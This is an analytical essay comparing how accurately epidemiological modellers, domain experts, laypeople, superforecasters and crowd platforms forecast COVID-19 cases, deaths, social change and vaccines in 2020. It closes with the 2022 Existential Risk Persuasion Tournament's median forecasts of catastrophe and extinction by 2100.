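All thirteen of the pool's 90% intervals for week-ahead cases contained the outcome. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would achieve this about 25% of the time (0.9 to the 13th power). If each interval had only an 80% chance of containing the outcome, all thirteen would do so about 5% of the time. If each had a 97% chance, the figure would be about 67%. The record is therefore some evidence against serious overconfidence, but it can't show whether the intervals were well calibrated or too wide. McAndrew and Reich call the forecasts calibrated, but also say the uncertainty was perhaps too broad.

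These calculations treat the thirteen weeks as independent. They were not, because modellers who underestimate how fast an outbreak is growing tend to predict too low several weeks in a row. The problem is worse for the five forecasts of deaths in 2020. All five intervals contained the actual number, but all five were forecasts of that same number, so together they are little better than a single test.

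Recchia and colleagues give a much less favourable account of the survey of 16–17 March. The pool's published 80% interval for total cases on 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, but the outcome was 33,404. For 29 March, FiveThirtyEight reported an 80% interval of 10,500 to 81,500, but the outcome was 139,061. Recchia and colleagues infer from FiveThirtyEight's chart that the 29 March outcome was above the highest values given by 15 of the 18 modellers. They regard both misses as examples of overconfidence among specialists.

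Both accounts can be correct. The forecast for 29 March was made nearly two weeks ahead, so it is not one of the thirteen. The forecast for 22 March is one of them, but the outcome could have been above the pool's 80% interval and still inside its 90% interval if it fell between the 90th and 95th percentiles. That would require the 95th percentile to be at least 38% higher than the 90th.

A gap of that size is plausible. In the 30 March forecast of deaths, the 90th percentile was 1 million and the upper end of the 90% interval was 1.7 million. With 18 modellers, 5% of the pool is slightly less than one person's whole distribution, so one or two people with very high upper limits can raise the top of a 90% interval a lot. The weekly summaries and the 2022 paper may also have pooled the forecasts slightly differently. The median of 262,500 deaths in the 30 March summary implies a chance above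 50% of more than 250,000 deaths, but the paper gives 46% for the same survey.

Most individual modellers were far more overconfident than the pool. Taken literally, the triangular distributions of those 15 modellers gave zero probability to the outcome on 29 March, so each would get a log score of minus infinity. The pool avoided that score only because three other modellers had named higher limits.

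By May the pool may have erred in the opposite direction. According to the Metaculus essay, the pool gave a 24% probability to the range that contained the actual number of total cases on 10 May, while the site's own forecasters gave that range 63%.

### The "unskilled forecaster" and the attempt to weight experts

McAndrew and Reich compared the modellers with an imaginary "unskilled forecaster". They divided the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the unskilled forecaster gave it, then subtracted one, so a score above zero was better than unskilled. On deaths in 2020, the median modeller scored above zero in all five surveys. On week-ahead cases, the median modeller scored below zero in the first five surveys and above zero in seven of the last eight.

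Beating this benchmark proves little, because it was built from the modellers' own answers. For questions about the smallest, most likely and largest values, the unskilled forecaster spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers given by any modeller. A single extreme answer could make this range so wide that each number received little probability, and anyone roughly right could easily beat the benchmark. For questions requiring percentiles, the unskilled forecaster was given the median of the modellers' medians. For questions with several ranges, it assigned each range the same probability, so its score depended on where the organisers had drawn the boundaries.

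The same construction helps explain the modellers' poor results in the early weeks. If cases rose above most modellers' upper limits, those modellers had given the outcome no probability, while the unskilled forecaster still gave it some as long as one modeller had named a high enough number. A forecast that continued the previous week's growth would have been a more useful comparison, since health officials could have made it without consulting experts.

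On 44 questions with probabilistic forecasts and known outcomes, the pooled forecast ranked in the top half for accuracy 36 times. On average it did better than 73% of the individual forecasts, a higher average than that of any modeller who had completed at least ten surveys. It was rarely the most accurate forecast, but nobody could have known in advance which modeller would beat it.

McAndrew and Reich also tried giving more weight to modellers with better past scores. In another version, the weights also depended on how widely each modeller spread their probability. Neither version was significantly more accurate than equal weights, because the modellers who did well in one survey did not reliably do well in the next.

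There was little data for learning the weights. On average, a modeller took part in about six surveys and made around twenty forecasts with measurable outcomes, compared with about 200 forecasts per person in the first two years of the intelligence tournament. Many of the twenty also depended on the same factor, the epidemic's growth rate. A modeller who habitually forecast high numbers would have looked skilled in early March, and giving that modeller extra weight would have made the pooled forecast worse once growth slowed.

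## British experts, social scientists and the public in spring 2020

The surveys of American modellers didn't include the public, so they can't show how much the modellers' training helped. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in Britain the same four questions, and nearly all answered between the 7th and the 12th. They counted epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, virologists and clinicians as experts, because journalists were asking these professions for predictions. Some laypeople found the instructions confusing, so the researchers mainly compared the experts with the 524 laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

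The table gives each group's median answer. The outcome for deaths is an official count, and the other three are estimates.

| | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections in 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
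| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

The experts' median forecast for UK deaths was 60% too low, and the numerate laypeople's was 67% too low. This difference is statistically significant when error is measured as the number of deaths by which people were wrong (p = 0.03), but not when it is measured as the ratio between forecast and outcome (p = 0.07). German laypeople were also far too optimistic. Recchia and colleagues cite a mid-March survey in which Germans predicted their country's deaths for the whole of 2020. The toll passed their median forecast 16 days later.

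### Why the experts' lead was largest on fatality rates

Participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. Recchia and colleagues turned each range into a probability distribution, with 75% of the probability spread evenly inside the range and the rest just outside it, up to half the range's width on either side. An expert who answered 20,000 to 40,000 deaths therefore gave no probability to fewer than 10,000 or more than 50,000. They then averaged the distributions into a linear pool for each group and scored the pools with the continuous ranked probability score:

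CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − o(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be x or lower, and o(x) is 1 if it turned out to be x or lower and 0 otherwise. For each value of x, the squared term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be 50,000 deaths or fewer. The integral adds up these scores over all values of x, and lower totals are better.

| | Experts' score | Numerate laypeople's score | Experts' advantage |
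|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 24,301 | 31,301 | 22% |
| UK infections | 3.2 million | 3.6 million | 10% |
| Fatality rate, worldwide | 7.4 | 26.6 | 72% |
| Fatality rate, UK | 3.5 | 20.3 | 83% |

Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on fatality rates because they knew the preliminary estimates. Researchers had spent months measuring how deadly the virus was, and a statistician who followed their work could repeat a published figure. Nobody could look up how many people would die by December, because that depended on how long the government would keep its restrictions, how far people would follow them and whether there would be a second wave.

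The result for infections is harder to interpret. The typical expert was wrong by a factor of 3.2 and the typical numerate layperson by a factor of 8. But the CRPS measures errors in numbers of people, and by that standard both groups were millions short. The experts' answers also varied widely around their median of 4 million. Half of the experts were wrong by at least 5.6 million, meaning they answered 800,000 or less, or about 12 million or more. Some of this spread probably came from uncertainty about the present, namely how many people had already caught the virus by April.

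Laypeople's errors partly cancelled out in their predictions of deaths. Multiplying the numerate laypeople's medians for UK infections and the UK fatality rate gives 24,000 deaths, close to the 25,000 they predicted. Their figure for infections was an eighth of the later estimate, but their fatality rate was two and a half times too high. They may have been thinking of deaths among confirmed cases, which made the disease look both rarer and deadlier than it was. The experts understood the disease much better, but the two groups would have scored nearly the same if judged only on the death toll.

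### Intervals that were too narrow

If the experts had been well calibrated, about 75% of their ranges should have contained the outcome. Only 36% did for UK deaths, 40% for UK infections, 42% for the worldwide fatality rate and 57% for the UK fatality rate, so the experts were overconfident even about fatality rates, the subject they knew best. The figures for numerate laypeople were 16%, 12%, 10% and 27%, in the same order. Across all four questions, the University of Cambridge gives 44% for experts, 16% for numerate laypeople and 12% for all laypeople.

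These percentages come from hundreds of ranges but only four outcomes, all from the same epidemic. One of those outcomes, the number of UK infections, is calculated from UK deaths and the UK fatality rate. A group can be well calibrated over many epidemics and still miss badly in one that surprises everybody. Participants may also have looked more overconfident than they were because they gave their best estimate before their range, and people who do this tend to keep the range close to the estimate.

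Overconfidence among experts is common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies in which professionals gave 90% intervals, mostly for real problems in their own fields. In every study, fewer than 90% of the intervals contained the true value. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, only 37% of published predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best case" scenarios were too pessimistic. Experts overestimated Ebola and underestimated COVID-19, so raising their forecasts of the next epidemic would not reliably correct them, whereas wider intervals would have helped in both cases.

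An analysis of more than 3,500 forecasts from intelligence analysts' reports found that the analysts were systematically underconfident rather than overconfident, possibly because they had to answer for their mistakes. The British experts were answering an informal survey and had little to lose from being wrong.

### Who the British experts were, and what counted as true

Recchia and colleagues recruited their 140 experts through social media. The group included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers and 35 clinicians, but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist (some people had more than one role). Recchia points out that such people have relevant expertise, "but not necessarily the most relevant". The results may not apply to government advisers, who have more information and more reason to be careful. The survey had no group of skilled forecasters, so it compares experts only with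 non-experts.

The three estimated outcomes all depend on October 2020 estimates by the COVID-19 response team at Imperial College London. Recchia and colleagues took the UK fatality rate from the team, and divided UK deaths by that rate to get the number of infections. For the worldwide rate, they weighted the team's estimates for each age group by the world's age distribution. Van Elsland's *COVID-19 deaths* reports that the team put the fatality rate in high-income countries at 1.15%, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.78% to 1.79%. Applied to the British death toll, that interval implies between 4.2 million and 9.7 million infections. The experts' median of 4 million may therefore have been only slightly too low, but the laypeople's medians were far below even the bottom of that range.

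### Psychologists and the direction of social change

Psychologists also made predictions in the press, often about matters with no published figure comparable to a fatality rate. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (2023), collected 719 statements that 213 psychological scientists made in news articles between mid-March and mid-May 2020. About 28% were predictions, and 27% concerned subjects outside the scientist's own field. Nearly half came with no justification. When scientists gave one, they cited research only about a fifth of the time and usually pointed to current events, such as people hoarding toilet paper.

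Hutcherson and colleagues tested predictions of this kind by asking 717 scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, and 394 American laypeople how American society would change. Good national data later became available for ten of the topics, including depression, trust and violent crime. After six months, the scientists had been right about the direction of change 50.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The laypeople did about equally well, and the data favoured a model with no difference between the groups by 95 to 1.

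However, the scientists' accuracy varied far more between topics than it would have if they had guessed at random. On depression, 89% were right, as were 73% on political polarisation. But only 17% were right about loneliness and 13% about life satisfaction, which most had expected to fall. Combining the forecasts would not have removed these widely shared errors. A majority vote would have been right on five topics, wrong on four and evenly split on the tenth.

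Timing may explain some of the failures. Hutcherson and colleagues measured change from April or early May 2020, when the first shock had already hit. Someone who correctly believed that the pandemic had lowered life satisfaction could still be wrong about whether satisfaction would rise or fall after that. Predictions for one year ahead were less accurate. On the five topics that had data, 35% of answers were right, and on depression only 9% were.

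Hutcherson and colleagues also tested whether unforeseeable events explained the errors, in which case scientists should have done better when looking back. In the autumn, a new group of 270 scientists estimated how the same topics had changed over the previous six months, and they were right 51.9% of the time. Scientists' accuracy had improved no more than laypeople's. Most of the relevant data were still unpublished, so the scientists had to rely on news and personal experience, like everyone else. The test therefore didn't measure how well they would have interpreted good data, but it suggests that training in psychology does little to make up for a lack of data.

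### Giving social scientists data and time

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments. In the first, 86 teams received 39 months of American data and predicted monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. They could choose from 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, polarisation and several kinds of racial and gender bias. The organisers gave the same data to 802 laypeople. The second tournament, with 120 teams, began in November 2020 and covered the remaining six months.

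To compare measures on different scales, the organisers divided each forecast's average error by the average monthly change in the data from before the pandemic. A score of 1 means that the forecast was as accurate as always predicting, in that earlier period, that next month would be the same as this one.

The teams were significantly more accurate than laypeople on four of the 12 measures (life satisfaction, polarisation and two kinds of gender bias), and neither group was significantly better on the other eight. A second statistical analysis found substantial evidence of a difference only for life satisfaction. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* describes the experts as often worse than the public, which is more than these results show. However, the teams chose their own topics, while the organisers assigned topics to laypeople at random, so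 the comparison if anything favoured the teams.

The teams also had trouble beating three simple statistical methods. One used the historical average, another extended a straight line, and the third let the latest value drift at random by amounts typical of the past. The teams did significantly better than all three methods on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second, but in the second they did significantly worse than the straight line on polarisation.

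New data seem to explain much of the improvement. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average score for November to April improved from 2.54 for forecasts made in May to 1.99 for forecasts made with six more months of data. The shorter time horizon seems a less likely explanation, because in the first tournament the teams were less accurate about the first six months than about the last six. Many had based their forecasts on values from early 2020. Several measures moved sharply away from those values and later began to return, so the same forecasts were closer in the later months.

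### What the more accurate teams had in common

Teams that used past data were more accurate than those that relied on theory or intuition alone. In the first tournament, only the teams that used data beat laypeople. Forecasts based on theory or intuition made up 42% of all forecasts in that tournament and, according to UCLA Anderson Review, 30% of those by the five best teams on each topic. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones, and adding the course of the pandemic to a model did not significantly improve its accuracy.

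Teams did slightly better on a topic if one of their members had published research on it, but a team's own rating of its expertise did not predict its accuracy. This may help explain why Hutcherson and colleagues, who asked scientists to report their own expertise, found no benefit from it. All the characteristics of teams and methods together explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, and which topic a team was forecasting mattered much more.

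The Forecasting Collaborative suggests that social scientists' theories may be part of the problem. Social scientists mostly study individuals and small groups, often in laboratories, and the effects they find may weaken or disappear across a whole society. Their training also emphasises explaining results they already have. A psychologist may know that isolation harms people without knowing whether a national measure of loneliness will be higher in October than in April. The British experts had the same difficulty with the death toll, because knowing roughly how dangerous an infection was told them little about how many people would be infected.

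Participants with experience of earlier forecasting tournaments also tended to be more accurate, though again only slightly. About 80% of participants had never made forecasts before, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

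## Skilled forecasters and mixed crowds in the first months of the pandemic

Neither the surveys of American modellers nor the British survey included a group with a proven forecasting record. From January 2020, such people were answering other questions about the coronavirus for the company Good Judgment, on the public site Metaculus, and on a disease-forecasting platform that Johns Hopkins University had started a year earlier. Most accounts of Good Judgment's results come from the company or from journalists who interviewed its staff, so its successes are much easier to find than its failures.

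### 100,000 to 200,000 cases by 20 March

Good Judgment's best-known early forecast was for the number of cases that the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported by 20 March 2020. The company opened the question on 28 January, when the latest WHO count was 2,798, and offered five answers, from fewer than 10,000 to more than 200,000. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) lists 831 participants on the company's public site, more than four times the usual number. The company's professional superforecasters also answered it.

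In June, Law (2020) counted the result as a success in the *Time* magazine article *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, writing that the team had predicted in early February that there would be between 100,000 and 200,000 cases, and that the world had reached 200,000 one day before the deadline. The forecasters had grasped the scale of the outbreak early, since even the bottom of that range was 36 times the count when the question opened. But the correct answer was another of the question's five options, "more than 200,000".

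Law gives no probability for the February forecast, but some from March are on record. *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a bulletin from the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, reports that the superforecasters' probability for 100,000 to 200,000 cases peaked at 96% in early March. On 13 March it was still 86%, with 13% on more than 200,000. The WHO had by then counted 125,288 cases, so only those two answers remained possible. The forecast of 13 March scores about 1.5 on the doubled Brier scale. The worst possible score is 2, and even odds on the two remaining answers would have scored 0.5.

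The forecasters were nearly right about the number of cases. Sell and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that penalises a miss less if the probability was on a range next to the correct one. The forecast scores about 0.38 by that rule, still three times worse than the 0.125 for even odds.

The bulletin contains a possible explanation for the forecasters' error. The WHO had added about 7,000 cases on 12 March, and Eurasia Group calculated that at that rate the total would reach around 190,000 by 20 March, while warning that wider spread and more testing could easily push it above 200,000. The 190,000 figure does not account for exponential growth. Seven thousand new cases on top of 118,000 is growth of 5.9% a day, which would bring the total to about 198,000 after eight days. At 6.1% a day, it would have passed 200,000. Daily new cases had just risen from 5,000 to 7,000, so 86% was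 very confident for a forecast that depended on growth not speeding up.

The public site's last crowd forecast gave 100% to the correct answer, but the site kept the question open until the WHO had reported the result. Final forecasts on such sites are weak evidence of foresight. This also applies to a question about how many US states would have cases at the end of February, on which the final forecast gave 95% to the correct range (Good Judgment Open, 2020).

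Some questions also had answer ranges too low to test forecasters well. In February, Good Judgment asked how many deaths the WHO would have reported by 1 June, and the highest available answer was "more than 5,500". According to Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus* (2020), the count passed that level by 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline. A forecaster who expected 6,000 deaths and one who expected 300,000 would have chosen the same answer and received the same score.

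### A year-ahead forecast of deaths, and the questions Good Judgment reviewed

Good Judgment's most impressive early forecast was for deaths worldwide by 31 March 2021. On 17 March 2020, the superforecasters' implied median was roughly 2.5 million, 11% below the eventual count of 2,818,245. Terry Murray, an adviser to the company, gave these figures to Krueger more than two years later for an article in the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine.

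Organisers calculate an implied median from the probabilities forecasters give to ranges. If forecasters give 40% to fewer than 2 million deaths and 20% to between 2 and 3 million, the median falls halfway through the second range, at 2.5 million. Krueger does not report the superforecasters' actual probabilities, and the median alone does not show whether they thought 10 million deaths quite likely or almost impossible. The median was also this close to the outcome partly by luck, because the toll depended on vaccines and new variants that nobody could foresee in detail.

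Murray told Krueger that the company could find no other public year-ahead forecasts to compare with its own. In the same week, the American modellers were predicting deaths to the end of 2020, but only for the United States. The superforecasters had made their forecast for a nonprofit organisation, probably Open Philanthropy. On the same day, Muehlhauser (2020) announced in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* that Open Philanthropy had hired Good Judgment to publish and track COVID-19 forecasts. By then the superforecasters included top forecasters recruited from the public site as well as veterans of the intelligence tournament.

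Good Judgment's review of its own forecasts, *COVID-19* (2022), covers nine questions about reopening, such as when baseball, Disney World and the New York schools would return. The Brier scores, measured over the whole time each question was open, average 0.10 on the doubled scale, which is excellent. The best score was 0.007, for both the New York schools and the return of major sport, and the worst was 0.298, for the return of spectators to German football. In July the superforecasters favoured the correct date for German football. They abandoned it in August, when Chancellor Merkel ruled out crowds, but the clubs admitted some fans in September.

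But these nine questions come from more than 40 COVID-19 questions that resolved between March 2020 and August 2021. The others covered topics such as cases, hospital admissions, deaths, vaccines and American stimulus spending. Good Judgment says it chose the nine because few other people were forecasting the return to normal life. For the same reason, the review has no rival forecasts to score, so it compares its results with remarks in the press. For example, Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious-disease expert, implied in April 2020 that there might be no baseball or American football that year. Such remarks don't include probabilities, and someone who collects them afterwards can easily pick the ones that turned out wrong.

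Marc Koehler, a vice president of Good Judgment, told *Time* that epidemiologists give the best answers about how a virus spreads through a herd, but that forecasters excel when the herd consists of people and governments making decisions. The reopening scores fit his view. The superforecasters considered how much money the baseball season and the Florida theme parks stood to lose and what similar businesses were doing abroad, and an expert on viruses has no special knowledge of these subjects.

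### Early forecasts on Metaculus

As early as 19 January, Metaculus had a question about the number of infections before 2021, *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020). Final forecasts are still available for three questions about confirmed cases. Two are about the worldwide total, one on 17 February (Metaculus, *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus will be reported*, 2020) and the other on 2 March (posted by the user Tamay, 2020). The third, Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020), is about the total for the rest of the world on 2 March.

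| Confirmed cases | Final median | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 17 February | 75,500 | 71,800 | 5% too high |
| Worldwide, 2 March | 94,100 | 89,197 | 5% too high |
| Outside China, 2 March | 7,847 | 9,171 | 14% too low |

Each question closed the day before its outcome, so the medians mainly show how well 60 to 80 people could forecast one day ahead. The medians were slightly too high for the worldwide total, most of which was in China, where the outbreak was slowing. They were too low for the total outside China, where the outbreak was speeding up.

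Metaculus also scores the community's forecasts over the life of a question against an even spread of probability across the range of possible answers. A score of zero means the community did no better than the even spread. The community scored 68.1 on the February question but −13.9 on cases outside China, which suggests that its forecasts earlier in February were considerably worse than the final median. Cases outside China mattered more to anyone deciding whether to prepare for a pandemic.

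*A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was an early attempt to compare Metaculus with experts. It started from the American modellers' forecast for late March, which was about a sixth of the actual count, but found no Metaculus forecast of the same quantity.

A commenter on the post reported that by late April and May, generalists on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open were usually beating the modellers' surveys at forecasting one week ahead. The modellers' surveys then began to include Metaculus predictions of the same quantities. The modellers did slightly better in the first direct comparison, but Metaculus users moved ahead again when more data came in. Leech and Yagudin also conclude in their IFP article that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts on American cases and deaths.

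If the generalists did forecast better one week ahead, Koehler's explanation does not fully account for it. The commenter points out that infected people take several days to develop symptoms and more days to get a test result, so a lockdown announced today hardly affects next week's count. Good political judgement would therefore have helped little. The generalists must have had a better idea of how many people were already infected, or of how testing and reporting would change, but epidemiologists should know at least as much about those things. The generalists may have put in more effort, since a forecaster on Metaculus can update a forecast every day, while the modellers filled in a weekly survey.

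### The Johns Hopkins and Hypermind platform

Health professionals and skilled forecasters answered the same questions on a platform that Johns Hopkins ran with the forecasting company Hypermind from January 2019 to March 2020. The organisers recruited participants through infectious-disease newsletters and professional networks, and invited forecasters whom Hypermind had vetted on its political and business markets. Of the 562 participants, 54% worked in public health, 15% worked in other health fields and 31% reported no health background. Only 11 of the 132 Hypermind forecasters had a health background.

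They made forecasts on 61 questions about 19 diseases, with 217 possible answers in all. Half of the questions were open for about a month or less. A typical question offered several ranges, such as 20 cases or fewer, 21 to 100, 101 to 300, and more than 300. The platform recorded everyone's current forecast each day, and a forecast carried over until the forecaster changed it.

The typical participant scored no better than chance but could still have known something about the questions, because overconfidence can cancel out knowledge in the score. Someone who gives 90% to one of two possible answers and is right 70% of the time scores 0.5 on the doubled scale, the same as someone who always says 50%. Forecasts that participants forgot to update probably hurt the scores as well, because an answer that was reasonable three weeks earlier could look foolish after a new case report.

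Pooling forecasts reduced both problems. Only six individuals did better than the simple average of everyone's forecasts, three beat the average of the most recent 30% of forecasts, and none beat the full algorithm, which scored 0.245.

After participants made a forecast on a question, the platform showed them the average of the most recent 30% of forecasts. Anyone who copied this average every day would have had a better Brier score than almost every other participant. The forecasts were therefore not independent, since some participants were reacting to the average they had seen.

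Sell and colleagues describe one question, open for 21 days, that asked participants to choose between four ranges. The correct range became the crowd's favourite for good on day 12, the same day that reports from the field ruled out one of the alternatives. Across all 61 questions, the correct answer became the lasting favourite, on average, 46% of the way through the time a question was open. The crowd did worse than chance on only six questions, and the organisers found nothing those six had in common.

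The top ten had about the same share of people with a health background as the whole field, roughly seven in ten. Five of the ten were Hypermind forecasters, who made up only 23% of the field. Chance alone would put five or more of them in the top ten about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that Hypermind's vetting made a difference. The scoring also complicates the comparison, because participants gained points for each day that they beat the median and none for days before they joined a question. Frequent forecasters could therefore outscore equally accurate people who answered fewer questions.

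The organisers added about one question a week, so most of the 61 questions came before the pandemic. The last round, from January to March 2020, focused on the new coronavirus. Sell and colleagues write that the crowd correctly predicted explosive growth, but they give no separate score for these questions and admit that several should have offered higher ranges. Forecasters seemed to do better on diseases with frequent, reliable official data. Few countries publish such data, and the organisers found it hardest to write usable questions about newly emerging outbreaks. The score of 0.245 therefore mostly reflects how well a crowd can forecast diseases that have a record of past outbreaks.

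### Comparing skill with expertise on the same questions

Sell and colleagues did not publish separate scores for health professionals and Hypermind forecasters. They referred to a companion paper in preparation, by Servan-Schreiber and others, that would compare forecasting skill with domain expertise. Servan-Schreiber, one of Sell's co-authors, works for Hypermind. In 2022, Leech and Yagudin described the companion paper as unpublished and reported that the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. They considered it the only study to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In their IFP article a year later, they attributed the result to a talk by Hypermind and added that experts with forecasting experience had done best.

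The 3% is hard to interpret without the paper. The 2022 review describes it as the difference between two pooled forecasts, whereas the IFP article describes it as the experienced forecasters' lead over the average expert. The article also mentions 217 forecasting problems, but 217 was the number of possible answers, not questions. Neither gives a margin of error for the 3%. Hypermind sells the services of skilled forecasters, so it has a reason to exaggerate their lead, but if it had done so it would presumably have claimed more than 3%.

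The measured difference is tiny. Three per cent of a Brier score of 0.25 is less than 0.01, while the organisers' algorithm improved on the simple average of the same forecasts by 26%. Leech and Yagudin note that the figure might understate the forecasters' advantage over ordinary experts, because all the experts on the platform had volunteered to forecast. But Hypermind had selected its forecasters from people with several years of practice, while nobody had selected the health professionals for accuracy, so a comparison with the best experts could have favoured the experts.

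### When a vaccine would arrive

Before 2020, the mumps vaccine was the fastest ever developed, taking about four years from laboratory to approval in the 1960s. Most vaccines took much longer. A forecaster who started with the outside view in spring 2020 would have thought a COVID-19 vaccine within a year extremely unlikely.

On 27 May 2020, the superforecasters gave a 9% chance to a vaccine being widely available before April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *'Superforecasters' Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). That was much higher than the historical record suggested, but still too low. British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December, and tens of millions of Americans had received a dose by the end of March. Whether vaccines were then "widely available" depends on the definition, since many states still restricted them to priority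 groups. If they were, the forecast scores 0.83 on the single Brier scale, where 1 is the worst possible score.

Fauci said in the same week that there was a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of 2020. Law contrasted this with the forecast of Steve Roth, a superforecaster and semi-retired market researcher, who expected one in mid-2021. The first vaccine was authorised before the end of 2020, as Fauci had suggested, and about half a year earlier than Roth expected.

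Fauci had information that forecasters could not get from past development times. The institute he led was helping to develop one of the leading vaccine candidates, so he knew how trials were going and how many steps companies were carrying out at the same time. Governments were also paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which removed a delay that had slowed earlier projects. Discounting what Fauci said turned out to be a mistake, but a superforecaster had good reason to do it, because officials involved in a project are often too optimistic about its schedule.

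Fauci's vaccine forecast is too little evidence to conclude that experts were better at forecasting vaccines, because he was only one expert and gave no probability. "Ready" is also a lower bar than "widely available", so he and the superforecasters could in principle both have been right. He had also been wrong about baseball, where the superforecasters were nearly perfect. The superforecasters' vaccine forecasts improved as news from the trials came in. Krueger reports that the European Central Bank cited their growing confidence over the summer of 2020 that a vaccine would arrive by early 2021. Good Judgment's 2022 review includes none of the vaccine questions.

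### Later crowds and computer models

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) compared a mixed crowd with computer models on identical questions. The crowd, mostly the researchers' colleagues at a London centre for disease modelling, made weekly predictions from October 2020 to March 2021. For predictions two weeks ahead, the crowd's error score was 11% lower than that of the combined models for cases, but 26% higher for deaths. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which can be used in a model, whereas the number of cases depends on behaviour and testing, which are harder to model. The crowd was overconfident even when it beat the models.

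Bosse and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people outperformed models on two seasons of American influenza, for which forecasters could look back on previous winters. In the same study, people did slightly worse than models on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then almost unknown in the Americas.

*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) combined models with predictions from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open in the first half of 2021. Only 16 invited experts could take part alongside the sites' ordinary users, and American cases and deaths were falling then, so the study doesn't show how well either group forecasts the start of an epidemic.

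### Why the headline errors do not rank the groups

The superforecasters' median for deaths worldwide was 11% too low, and the British experts' median for British deaths was 60% too low. This gap doesn't establish that the superforecasters were far better, because the two groups answered different questions. The superforecasters' question covered a longer period, and a worldwide total averages out surprises in individual countries. The British experts answered three weeks later, with more data, so the timing doesn't explain their larger error.

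Forecasts of cases are even harder to compare, because the size of an error depends on how fast the epidemic is growing. In mid-March, the WHO's worldwide count rose by about 7% a day, while the American count rose by about 38% a day. If two forecasters each expected half the true growth rate, after a week the worldwide forecast would be 21% too low and the American forecast 65% too low. The American modellers' errors in March were large partly because they were asked about the United States.

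Comparisons on the same questions show much smaller differences. Metaculus was sometimes more accurate than the modellers and sometimes less. The one reported result from the Johns Hopkins platform was a 3% advantage for forecasters, in an unpublished study of mostly familiar diseases. These results don't support the view that either skilled forecasters or experts were generally much better in early 2020. They suggest that people with both kinds of skill were especially accurate, and that the organisers gained more from pooling forecasts well than from choosing one group over the other.

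In his interview with *Time*, Tetlock credited some public health experts with warning early about the danger of a coronavirus pandemic, but argued that talented amateurs then seemed better at putting probabilities on what would happen next. Leech and Yagudin write that one of the first warnings about COVID-19 also came from an amateur, an anonymous Metaculus user, while many experts were playing down the risk. But warnings can't be scored like forecasts unless someone also counts the false alarms, and nobody has published that count for either group's warnings in early 2020.

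## The 2022 tournament on existential risks

During the pandemic, experts and skilled forecasters mostly made their predictions separately, and nobody paid them to persuade each other. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose research director is the economist Ezra Karger, paid 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to try to do so in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants forecast the risks from nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI, some as far ahead as 2100, along with dozens of shorter-term developments.

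### How the tournament worked

A few months earlier, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks, partly because it is hard to find short-term events that reveal much about the distant future. The new tournament therefore rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

The superforecasters had earned their title in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological threats, and some studied existential risk in general. Everyone first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, then joined teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts until 31 October.

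Each team also summarised its members' main arguments. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations, as Hadshar describes in a post written with the Institute. Predictions for 2024 or 2030 can be checked within a few years. For later dates, the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring.

### The forecasts for 2100

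In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the world population to below 5,000. The table shows the median forecast probability of each before 2100. A dash marks a risk for which Hadshar gives only the superforecasters' median.

| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
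|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | – | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | 0.8% | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | 1% | – | 0.0018% |

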